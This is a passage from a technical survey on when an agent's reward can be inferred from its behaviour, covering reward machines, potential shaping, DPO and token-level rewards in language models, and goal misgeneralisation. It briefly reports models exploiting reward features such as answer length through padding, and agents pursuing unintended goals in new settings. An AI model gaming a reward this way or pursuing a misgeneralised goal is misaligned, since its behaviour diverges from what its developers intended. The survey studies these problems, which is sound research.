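The smaller machine can produce the same behaviour because a potential on the memory can shift reward between steps. The discount rate was 0.99, so receiving 1 at every later step is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99 at the moment of success. Shaping with a potential of 100 for success and 0 for the other memory states adds 0.99 × 100 = 99 to the step that completes the task and 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 to each step after it. The rewards after success become zero, as they are after failure, so both endings can share one memory state. The difference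 in value between them moves to the steps that lead into that state.

The observer can still learn that the agent prefers the first ending, because this preference affects how it moves the blocks beforehand. But the lasting reward has become a one-time reward, and the recovered memory no longer records how the task ended, so it can't be used to check whether the agent succeeded.

### Working from a finite record

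A real observer has to estimate the prefix tree policy by counting how often the agent took each action after each sequence. Two estimates will almost always differ a little, even if the memory is the same, so Shehab and colleagues added a test. Let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the two estimated action probabilities in some base state. For each sequence, the probability that the estimate is off by more than d/2 is at most

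(2ᵏ − 2) exp(−nd²/8)

where k is the number of actions and n the number of times the agent faced that choice. If these bounds for the two sequences add up to no more than a chosen threshold, the pair counts as a negative example.

In the errand, the probabilities 94% and 10% differ by 0.84 for each of the two actions, so d = 1.68. With a threshold of 0.05, about 13 visits after each sequence are enough. If the probabilities were 55% and 45%, the observer would need about 880 visits after each sequence. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

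Some false examples will pass the test anyway, and even one can leave the satisfiability problem without a solution. Shehab and colleagues therefore also use a version of the problem that satisfies as many of the negative examples as possible while enforcing the other conditions.

In two simulated block tasks with runs of 20 steps, the number of machines that fitted the data fell as the observer saw more demonstrations. It could not fall below two, because swapping the names of two memory states always gives another machine that fits.

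| Demonstrations | Machines that fit, three configurations in order | Machines that fit, forbidden configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

In the second task, even a million demonstrations did not rule out a machine that ignored the forbidden configuration at one stage. The observer can reject this machine only after seeing enough runs in which the agent passes through that configuration and later builds the first configuration again. The agent acts at random after the forbidden configuration, so it seldom repeats any particular sequence.

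Shehab and colleagues then used a simulated robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. They divided its positions and speeds into 17.4 million states and recorded a million runs. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the negative examples were false, depending on the threshold, and no machine satisfied all of them. The more tolerant version found two machines, counting those that differ only by renaming as one. Using the true machine to remove the false examples gave the same two, so the remaining ambiguity came from a lack of data about some sequences.

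The evidence from real animals is weaker. Shehab and colleagues used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 locations, and labelled each location as water, home or elsewhere. They recovered a machine, but the rewards they computed for it reproduced the mice's choices poorly. The distance between the predicted and observed policies was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a policy that chooses at random. Allowing a third memory state raised the distance slightly, to 2.71. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, because the mice never took most of the available actions in most places. The researchers had to replace these zeros with 0.05 to compute a reward. The result shows that the method can run on such data, but not that the mice used this memory.

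### When the labels are unknown too

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, by the same researchers, removes the need for someone to decide which base states share a label. It adds variables for the label of each base state, and the solver searches for labels and memory updates together. The sufficient sequence length stays the same. In the patrol task, sequences of up to nine cells gave 36 solutions, one for each combination of the six ways to rename the memory states and the six ways to rename the labels. The solutions differed only in these names, so the observer had worked out from behaviour alone which cells formed a room.

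This makes the search much larger. Those sequences gave 414 million negative examples, which took up about 25 gigabytes, so the researchers used only a sample of them. They also developed a way for the observer to choose which histories to ask about. The observer starts with machines that fit the shorter sequences, then looks for pairs of longer histories that about half of these machines merge and half keep apart. If the agent chooses differently after the two histories, every machine that merges them is ruled out.

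This method narrowed 1,152 candidates to the 36 correct solutions in 96.6% of trials by a length of 13, using fewer than 300,000 negative examples. Randomly chosen questions still left an average of 378 candidates at that length. However, each question requires the agent's exact action probabilities after a particular history, and the researchers leave open how well the method would work with estimates from limited data.

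### Searching for the most probable machine

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, search for the memory and the rewards together. They assume a Boltzmann-rational agent and score each candidate machine by combining the likelihood of the agent's actions with a prior that favours simple machines. To compute the likelihood, they run the recorded labels through the machine to find the memory state at each step, solve the augmented problem, and calculate how probable the agent's actions would be. Under the prior, each transition has a probability of 3/4 of earning nothing and 3/5 of leaving the memory unchanged.

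Even for the errand, two memory states, three labels and possible rewards of 0 and 1 allow 2⁶ × 2⁶ = 4,096 machines. Topper and colleagues' tasks allowed millions, so they used simulated annealing, which changes a machine at random and usually keeps changes that raise its score. It also keeps some that lower the score, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. They gave the data less weight relative to the prior, because otherwise the prior would have made almost no difference.

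In three gridworlds, they trained a new agent on the inferred machine and compared its true reward per run with that of the expert:

| Task | Memory states | Expert | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach a charger, and dry off first if wet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| bring coffee to the office | 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| choose between weak and strong coffee | 4 | 1.37 | 2.00 |

The new agent could do better than the expert because the expert sometimes made mistakes. However, Topper and colleagues told the algorithm the correct number of memory states and the possible reward values. They also tested the new agent only in the environment where the expert had acted, so a machine with the wrong rewards could score just as well.

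The errand shows how that could happen. One machine gives 1 for delivering coffee, and another gives 1 for collecting it when the agent has none. Both make the same loop optimal, and the prior favours neither. They differ only in how bad each mistake is. When the agent has coffee, it loses 0.55 by turning back to the kitchen under the first machine and 0.45 under the second. When it has none, the losses for turning the wrong way are swapped. At the rationality level Topper and colleagues used, an agent in the hall would make either mistake less than once in a billion visits. Mistakes in the end rooms would be more common, but would still happen in no more than about one in 40,000 visits. An observer could not tell from any ordinary record which machine was right.

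### Observing rewards or returns

Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, consider an observer who can also see the rewards. They look for conflicts, where the same step earns different rewards at different times, as going from the hall to the office does in the errand. Their method needs no labels. It removes the conflicts by assigning a memory state to the start and end of every recorded step. The same step from the same memory state must always lead to the same next memory state and earn the same reward. The method starts with two memory states and adds more until such an assignment exists.

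Hyde and Santos's method finds the memory that the reward depends on, whereas Shehab and colleagues find the memory that the choices depend on. In the block task with a forbidden configuration, an observer who saw the rewards would see 1 at every step after success and 0 after failure, and so could not merge those two memory states. The observer would also have no free potential, since potential shaping would change the recorded rewards. If one reward depends on another, Hyde and Santos can also use earlier rewards as clues to the memory.

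People who judge behaviour often give only an overall score. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) assume that each trajectory comes with its total return, and that the reward for each step depends on a memory that builds up as the evaluator watches. They train a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, to predict rewards for each step that add up to this return. In one of their tasks, treasure is worth something only after the agent has picked up a key. In another, its value depends on how long the agent has spent in a charging zone.

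Early and colleagues simulated evaluators who gave scores based on known rewards, and the networks recovered both the rewards and the memory closely enough to train agents. An agent that received the network's memory as part of its state could match one that had the true memory. They limited this memory to two numbers because they knew in advance that two would be enough. Seeing only a run's total reward also leaves some doubt about which step earned it. In the errand without discounting, rewarding collected cups instead of delivered ones changes the total only if the agent starts a run with coffee or ends it with an undelivered cup.

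### What several periods of data identify

Economists have a similar problem when they observe many people for a few periods each and suspect that something unrecorded affects those people's choices. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, consider people who each belong to one of a small number of fixed types. The researcher wants to know how common each type is and how its members choose.

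Suppose half of a group of agents turn towards the office with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, independently each time. Half of all choices are then for the office, and an agent chooses it twice in a row with probability 0.41. A second group, in which 39% of agents always choose the office and the rest choose it with probability 0.18, gives the same two numbers. Observing a third choice distinguishes the groups, since agents in the first choose the office three times in a row with probability 0.365 and those in the second with probability 0.394.

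Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that three periods are also enough in a more general model if three conditions hold. The type must not affect how the recorded state changes, the recorded circumstances must take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must respond to them differently enough. When people's earlier choices also directly affect their later ones, six periods can be enough if the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time.

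Unlike a fixed type, memory changes over time. Hu and Shum (2012), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, allow the hidden variable to change at random between periods, as the unrecorded condition of an engine might. They prove that four periods of data determine the joint probabilities of the choices, the recorded state and the hidden variable if the process is stationary, and that five are enough if it is not. Their proof requires that the recorded and hidden variables together be Markov, and that the previous hidden value affect the current record only through the current hidden value. What the researcher records before and after a given period must also depend strongly enough on the hidden value in that period.

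The errand does not meet the last condition. Once the observer knows which way the agent left the hall, the next record is the same whether or not the agent had coffee, because entering either end room resets the coffee bit. Shehab and colleagues' method works on the errand because the recorded rooms determine the memory. If the coffee machine sometimes failed without the observer knowing, two identical sequences of rooms could lead to different memory states, and their model would no longer apply. Hu and Shum's model allows such chance events but requires that they be detectable from later behaviour. Under both models, the rewards stay ambiguous even when the observer knows the hidden process, because potentials on the recovered variable remain free.

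### Preferring the smallest machine

The memory must be limited in some way, because almost any behaviour fits some reward when the states are whole histories. If the number of memory states is limited, the model can fail to fit. No finite machine would fit the agent whose choices depended on prime numbers, and for any given limit, long enough sequences would show this. A small machine also makes predictions about histories the observer has not seen, and it allows fewer potentials.

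Shehab and colleagues' guarantee requires an upper limit on the size of the agent's machine, which the observer must get from a source other than behaviour. If the limit is too low, there may be no solution, or a machine that fits the recorded sequences may fail on longer ones. If the limit is higher than necessary, the guarantee requires longer sequences, because the required length grows with the square of the limit. Choosing the smallest machine that fits still keeps the inferred machine small.

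Choosing the smallest machine is an added assumption, and policy-equivalence does not justify it as a claim about the agent. An errand agent might remember every cup it has delivered and still choose its next room based only on whether it has coffee now. The smallest machine describes the memory that the agent's choices require, which is enough to predict those choices in the same environment. The forbidden configuration shows that the smallest machine can omit even a distinction in the agent's own reward machine, if the agent has no reason to act on it.

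There may also be more than one smallest machine, as the two machines for the errand show. The rule counts memory states without considering whether a state means the same thing in every room, so the observer needs another assumption, such as non-stuttering, to choose between the machines. The number of memory states needed also depends on the base state. If the base state includes the previous room, one memory state is enough to explain the errand agent's choices, and the algorithm will report that the agent needs no memory.

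## Language models: the prompt or the whole text as the state

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program draws one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer ends. There are two natural ways to describe this as a decision process. The state can be the prompt, with the whole answer as a single action, or all the text so far, with the next token as the action. Both describe the same system, but their reward equivalence classes differ.

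### The whole answer as one action

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to prompt x, using people's comparisons of answers. They then train the model to earn this reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The trained policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

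The second term replaces the entropy bonus of the soft-optimal policy, and β again sets how little it matters. (Papers on language models usually write β for what is 1/β here.) The solution is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + (1/β) log Z(x)

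If people's choices depend only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, because it depends only on the prompt x. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). They prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same comparisons and the same optimal policy. The converse also holds if the reference model gives every answer some probability, because the two policies then determine everything in the formula except Z(x), which leaves one free number per prompt. Adding a function of the prompt is potential shaping for a process that ends after one step. Direct preference optimisation uses the equivalent reward for which Z(x) = 1, a normalisation like the economists' anchor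 actions.

### The next token as the action

A year later, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same method from the second description. If s is the text so far and a is the next token, the next state s′ is simply s with a added at the end. There is no discounting, because every answer ends. Two rewards are now equivalent if they differ by potential shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

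The potential covers the prompt and every possible beginning of an answer. The policy and the reward are related by

(1/β) log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the text so far, including the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Adding this up over a whole answer cancels the values of all the partial answers. A finished answer has no value left to come, so the total reward is V(prompt) plus the sum of the log ratios on the left. That sum is the log ratio for the whole answer, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. The two descriptions therefore agree about whole answers, with V(prompt) = (1/β) log Z(x).

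This requires the potential to be the same for all finished answers. Otherwise, shaping could give one finished answer a larger bonus than another and change which one people prefer. The theorem in the 2024 paper sets the value of every finished answer to zero.

### Two tokens and four answers

Suppose the agent in the coffee errand is in the hall without coffee and asks a language model which two end rooms to visit next. The model has only two tokens, "kitchen" and "office", and every answer is two tokens long. The answer "kitchen, office" leads to a delivery and has a reward of 1, while the other three have a reward of 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of ¼. Let β be about 2.2, so that an answer with reward 1 becomes nine times as likely as one with reward 0. The trained model then gives the right answer with probability 9/12 and each of the others with probability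 1/12.

The first description has four rewards, one for each answer. The policy provides three independent numbers, so one degree of freedom remains in the rewards. The log ratios used in direct preference optimisation are 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the others, each equal to the original reward minus 0.5.

In the second description, the model chooses a token in three states: the prompt, the text after "kitchen" and the text after "office". Each state has two possible tokens, so there are six rewards. The behaviour is the same, so the policy again provides three numbers, which leaves three free. The table shows three members of the class.

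| Token | Probability | Original reward | Shaped reward | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kitchen" first | 83% | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |
| "office" first | 17% | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| "office" after "kitchen" | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| "kitchen" after "kitchen" | 10% | 0 | −1 | −0.73 |
| "kitchen" after "office" | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "office" after "office" | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original and the shaped reward, the right answer earns a total of 1 and the others earn 0. Under the log ratios, the totals are 0.5 and −0.5, so all three agree up to a constant, but their rewards for single tokens differ. The original reward gives 1 for "office" as the second token, while the shaped reward gives 1 for "kitchen" as the first token and subtracts it if the second token is wrong. We cannot tell which of these rewards the model was trained on by comparing answers or by watching it choose tokens. With a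 vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, answers of length two would leave 50,001 free numbers per prompt if the state is the whole text, but only one if the state is the prompt.

The behaviour does determine the last column, given the reference model and β. Every reward in the class leads to the same log ratios, which measure how much each token raises or lowers the value of the answer in progress. An observer can learn that "kitchen" was a good way to start, but not whether that token received any reward itself. In standard training, developers avoid this ambiguity by assigning the whole reward to the last token.

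Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this in 2024 with a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained on comparisons of whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview, then changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The log ratios changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. The researchers present this as a qualitative example. It suggests that comparisons of whole answers can teach a model which words make an answer worse, and behaviour can reveal this kind of credit.

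### Why the whole text is enough memory

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) writes the probability of an answer as a product of next-token probabilities, each of which depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far. A model with fixed weights has no other memory, because anything it computed earlier could be recomputed from the text. The whole text is therefore a sufficient state, and a test for missing memory would find nothing, as long as the text includes everything the model was given: the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, and any reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

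But this state is also the full history, so a good fit is no evidence that anyone trained the model on rewards. Rafailov and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that every language model is soft-optimal for some token-level reward, although that reward may not be "smooth or well-behaved". This includes a model that has only learned to predict web pages.

*Direct Value Optimization* (2025) points out that treating several tokens as one step does not change the probability of any text. A record of complete texts therefore contains as much information about behaviour as a record of single tokens. A record of prompts and final answers is coarser if it leaves out other text, and the effect depends on where that text came from:

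- If the model wrote it, as with reasoning before an answer, the observer can still estimate how likely each answer is for each prompt. But if the developers also rewarded short reasoning, the observer has nowhere to put that reward.
- If it came from outside, the frequencies also depend on how often it appeared. Suppose that in half of all requests, a hidden instruction tells the model that the agent already has coffee. The observer would then see different first rooms recommended for the same prompt, much like the observer who recorded only rooms.

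### Notes kept between sessions

Some systems let a model write notes in one session and read them in the next, which makes the notes a memory state. If the weights are fixed, the notes and the current text together are a sufficient state, but the conversation alone is not.

Notes also enlarge the class of equivalent rewards, even for an observer who can read them. Whole-answer rewards were determined up to a constant only because all finished answers had the same potential. If notes carry over, the process continues after each answer, and two answers can leave notes of different value, so their potentials can differ.

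Suppose the model recommends one room per session, over two sessions, and notes whether the agent now has coffee. The original reward is 1 for a delivery in the second session. Let the potential be 1 between the sessions if the note records coffee, and 0 otherwise. Recommending the kitchen in the first session then earns 1, and the delivery in the second earns 0. The model behaves the same way under both rewards, although its first answer earns 0 under the original reward and 1 under the new one. This is the two-token example with sessions in place of tokens. The model's behaviour fixes only the total reward over all the linked sessions, up to a constant.

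If developers also retrain the model between sessions, its weights change and become part of the state. An observer who pools records from before and after retraining mixes data from two policies.

### Inferring a reward for whole answers

Several studies have tried to infer what a language model was trained to do by comparing its answers before and after training. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known toxicity classifier as the reward to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then paired non-toxic outputs from each trained model with toxic outputs from its earlier version, and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher. The inferred rewards identified toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

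Joselowitz and colleagues define the state as the prompt and the tokens so far, but their inferred reward scores a whole output, so the ambiguity about tokens does not arise. They discuss a different ambiguity, in which eight of the 60 rewards they saved during one fit performed about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. They suggest these rewards reflect different human preferences, and that developers can choose the one that suits them. But adding the same number to every output's reward turns a penalty for toxic text into a bonus for all other text, without changing any comparison or policy. Only differences in the gap between toxic and non-toxic scores could matter. The study does not define an equivalence class that would separate these cases.

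In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to measure the ambiguity. They take the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer. They estimate a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single set, and update it in five rounds, each with new data. For a model with a billion parameters, the distribution became narrower in every round. They also used the average reward from each round to train new models. The model trained with the first-round reward avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken text. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the original reward.

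Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the width of the distribution and do not name an equivalence class. The distribution covers only rewards of the form they assumed, and that form excludes any term that depends on the prompt and any reward for single tokens. Their comparisons could not have revealed a term that depends only on the prompt, because such a term cancels. The distribution can therefore become very narrow while many equivalent rewards remain outside it.

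In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the reward depend on both the prompt and the answer. Their network is given one answer from the trained model and four from the model before training, and learns to identify the trained model's answer. As in direct preference optimisation, Z(x) cancels. In tests on models trained with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the inferred and known rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. New models trained on the inferred rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the originals, as judged by GPT-4, where 50% would mean no preference.

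Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can lead to the same policy, but they do not define the class of such rewards. They argue that they need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, because their aim is to find features that the model exploits, such as answer length, which it can increase by padding. They split the inferred reward into contributions from separate features. A feature that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to all five answers. That amount cancels, so the data do not determine the feature's weight, and its inferred contribution is not reliable. The weight on length does not have this problem, because length varies between answers to the same prompt.

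### Reading rewards off single tokens

Other researchers try to recover token-level rewards from the model itself. A model computes its next-token probabilities from scores called logits, using the same exponential formula that turns Q-values into a soft-optimal policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work that treats the logits as optimal Q-values and calculates a token's reward as Q(s, a) − V(s′).

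However, adding the same number to all the logits in a state does not change any probability. If we read the logits in the two-token example as Q-values and add 1 to both of them after "kitchen", the rewards for both second tokens rise by 1 and the reward for starting with "kitchen" falls by 1. This is potential shaping, and Rafailov and colleagues (2024) identify the potential with this free number in the logits. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) therefore equates logits with Q-values only up to a term C(s) for each state, and *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) equates them only after subtracting each state's average from both.

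*LC-ERD* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the recovered reward is unique and that the ambiguity is effectively gone. The reward it describes is unique only because of an added criterion, which is that it must have the smallest norm. In the two-token example, the reward with the smallest sum of squares gives 0.17 for starting with "kitchen", 0.58 for following it with "office", and −0.08 for either token after a first "office". It matches none of the three rewards in the table, and nothing in the model's behaviour favours it over them.

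Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Imitation* that ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the tokens of expert answers, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning and determines a reward only up to potential shaping. They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples. They then trained each model further, rewarding each token with its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. On three benchmarks, GPT-4o preferred the resulting models' answers to those of the fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons.

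Subtracting the halfway copy is not potential shaping, because it changes the totals of different answers by different amounts. Li and colleagues needed it because log-probabilities are never positive, so summing them favours short answers. Without the subtraction, the win rates were between 40% and 51%. They also tested a version that put the value terms back to recover the unshaped reward, and its win rates were 2 to 9 points lower than the full method's. They attribute this to noise in the estimated values, but their formula for that version has no term for the halfway copy, so shaping may not be the only difference between the two. Even so, two rewards with the same optimal policy need not be equally easy to learn from.

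Some systems learn to score reasoning from labels that record only whether the final answer was correct, then use the log ratios of single tokens to judge each step. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call these token scores weakly identified, because many ways of dividing credit fit the same final label. If the training data covered all four answers in the two-token example, the totals would determine every log ratio, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Real data cover only a few of the possible answers to each prompt, so more than one division of credit can fit them.

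Gao and colleagues train the score of every partial answer to predict whether the finished answer will be correct. On a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning steps, this raised the F1 score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 39.1, compared with 27.8 and 25.4 for two methods trained only on whole answers. They aim to estimate how likely a given policy is to succeed from each point onwards, which the data can determine. They do not define an equivalence class of rewards.

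That likelihood depends on the policy that finishes the answer. In the two-token example, a model that picks tokens at random succeeds 25% of the time from the prompt and 50% of the time after "kitchen", so the first token of the right answer adds 0.25 and the second adds 0.5. For the trained model, the chances are 75% and 90%, so the same two tokens add 0.15 and 0.1. Gao and colleagues therefore keep updating the scores with recent answers as the policy changes.

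## Changed environments that separate equivalent rewards

People often infer a reward to predict what an agent will do when something changes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues (2022). Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that there was little record of how people behave under lower taxes. The researchers inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. A reward that fits past behaviour is not enough for such a prediction, because two rewards that are equivalent in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another.

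### An action that drops the coffee

Suppose the agent in the coffee errand gets a new action, dropping the coffee while in the hall. This takes one step and leaves the agent in the hall without coffee. The observer has no data on this action and has to decide what reward to assign it. Zero seems natural, since dropping the coffee achieves nothing.

This works with the original reward. The agent never drops the coffee, because it is rewarded only for deliveries. But the observer may have inferred the equivalent shaped reward, which gives 0.9 for leaving the kitchen with coffee, −1 for carrying it back, and 0 for a delivery. The table shows the agent's total discounted reward for repeating one loop forever, starting in the kitchen, with γ = 0.9.

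| Loop | Steps | Original reward, 0 for dropping | Shaped reward, 0 for dropping | Shaped reward, −1 for dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deliver the coffee and return | 4 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| drop the coffee and return | 3 | 0 | 3.32 | 0 |
| carry the coffee back | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle case, the agent drops the coffee in the hall and goes back for more. This earns 0.9 every three steps and is worth 0.9/(1 − γ³) = 3.32. Delivering the coffee earns 0.9 every four steps and is worth 0.9/(1 − γ⁴) = 2.62.

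The last column shows what went wrong. The shaped reward came from a potential of 1 on "hall with coffee", so the same shaping would subtract 1 when the agent drops the cup. Omitting this penalty has the same effect as adding a bonus of 1 to the original reward for every dropped cup. A dropped cup is then worth as much as a delivered one, and the agent gets back to the kitchen a step sooner. The observer can't work out the right penalty because it depends on the potential, which the behaviour never revealed. If the potential is c instead of 1 and the penalty is omitted, the agent starts dropping cups once c exceeds about 0.79.

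### Actions whose outcomes change

The same thing can happen without any new action. Suppose the observer has inferred a reward of the form R(s, a) that differs from the true one by a potential Φ. The observer's reward includes γE[Φ(s′)], averaged over the outcomes in the old environment. In the new environment, harmless shaping would need the average over the new outcomes. The agent therefore acts as if the true reward had an extra term:

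γ(E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)])

For example, if the agent now spills its coffee half the time as it leaves the kitchen, the shaped reward still gives it 0.9 for leaving. Proper shaping would give 0.45, so the agent receives 0.45 too much and leaves the kitchen more readily than it should.

The ambiguity is much worse if the reward can also depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues consider two environments and assign an arbitrary number to each action whose outcome probabilities differ between them. They prove that some reward fits the behaviour in the first environment and gives each of these actions its assigned number as its average reward in the second. The proof solves two equations for each action, one for its average reward in each environment. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

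The agent that sets out for the office with coffee ends up in the kitchen one time in five. Let x be the reward for arriving at the office and y the reward for the wrong turn. The behaviour fixes only the average, 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8. Suppose a new sign reduces wrong turns to one time in ten. With x = −10.8 and y = 47.2, the old average is still 0.8, but the new one is 0.9x + 0.1y = −5. An agent trained on this reward after the sign goes up would have a strong reason not to set out, although under the true reward the sign makes setting out more valuable.

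This result does not apply if the observer can safely assume a reward of the form R(s, a). Only the extra term above remains, and it is small if the outcomes change little and the potential varies little.

### Two memories that come apart

In the old building, an observer could describe the errand's memory as "has coffee" or as "last end room visited", since the two matched on every history. They no longer match once the agent can drop the cup. After a drop, the last end room visited is still the kitchen, but the agent has no coffee. The hall now needs three augmented states instead of two.

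An agent rewarded for entering the office after the kitchen earns a reward of 1 even if it arrives empty-handed. It has no reason to drop the cup, because that takes an extra step. Its behaviour differs from that of an agent rewarded for deliveries if somebody takes the cup away in the hall. The delivery agent goes back to the kitchen for another cup, while the first agent walks on to the office and collects its reward.

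### Goal misgeneralisation

A trained system can also end up with the second kind of objective when its designers wanted the first. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts the standard example of an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for two goals that behaviour cannot distinguish in training but can elsewhere.

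Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this systematically in small mazes. They trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. When the training maze contains no other objects, heading for anything red and heading for any cross earn the same reward, as the two memories do in the old building. They trained 12 agents on one object each, and another 96 on one object and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

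Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features, even if the second object had none of them. Two agents with the same final task and reward could therefore pursue different goals in a new maze because their earlier training differed.

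### Watching the agent in several environments

Changed environments also give the observer new evidence. Cao and colleagues proved that watching soft-optimal agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, can determine the reward up to a constant. Let the environments have discount rates γ₁ and γ₂. An error in the inferred reward goes unnoticed in both only if it is potential shaping in both, perhaps with different potentials Φ and Ψ:

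γ₁E₁[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = γ₂E₂[Ψ(s′)] − Ψ(s) for every state and action

Constant potentials always solve these equations. If nothing else does, the reward is known up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. With n states, the equations have 2n unknowns, n for each potential, and form a matrix with one row for each state and action. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of independent equations, is 2n − 1. The errand with the coffee bit has four augmented states, so the rank has to be 7.

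If the second building differs only in that the kitchen door sticks one time in five and leaves the agent in the kitchen, the equations force the potential to be the same in "kitchen" and "hall with coffee". This rules out the shaped reward but leaves three of the four free numbers. If the office door sticks too, two remain. If an agent without coffee that heads for the office also ends up in the kitchen one time in five, only the constant remains.

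In general, if the discount rate stays the same, each combination of state and action whose outcome changes adds one equation and removes at most one free number. An observer using a description with n augmented states therefore needs at least n − 1 such changes, and each added memory state raises this minimum. A sticking door can count as several changes, one for each memory state in which the agent might try the door.

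Adding the drop action, by contrast, narrows the class of equivalent rewards only if the observer already knows the reward for dropping. In the building where the agent can drop the cup, its choices reveal how that reward compares with the others. But if the reward for dropping is also unknown, there are as many free parameters as before.

Changing the discount rate can separate more rewards. In the errand, two known discount rates are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, even if the building stays the same. With γ = 0.9, agents with the original and the shaped reward both leave the kitchen 78% of the time. With γ = 0.5 and the same β = 5, the agent with the original reward leaves 79% of the time and the agent with the shaped reward 92%, because an impatient agent no longer treats 0.9 now as equivalent to 1 a step later. Rolland and colleagues point out that two discount rates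 are enough under the same condition that lets an observer identify a state-only reward from a single environment. However, the observer has to know both discount rates precisely.

### Memory that no environment can resolve

Rolland and colleagues proved that if the next value of a state variable depends only on its previous value, no number of environments is enough to determine the reward, even up to a constant. The lamp that a colleague switches on and off is such a variable, so a bonus for having it on leaves the agent's behaviour the same in every building.

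A designer can create this problem by choosing a memory variable that the agent's movements don't change, such as a clock or a bit that records whether the number of steps is even. If the memory is the whole history, its length is a clock, so the observer can never rule out rewards that depend on the time. The coffee bit doesn't cause this problem because the agent's own movements change it.

Such a variable does not always prevent prediction. Rolland and colleagues tested a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent. Observing agents under different winds never determined the reward, and further observations after the fourth agent added nothing. But the inferred reward still led to the right behaviour under a wind that none of those agents had faced.

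### When the environments are too similar

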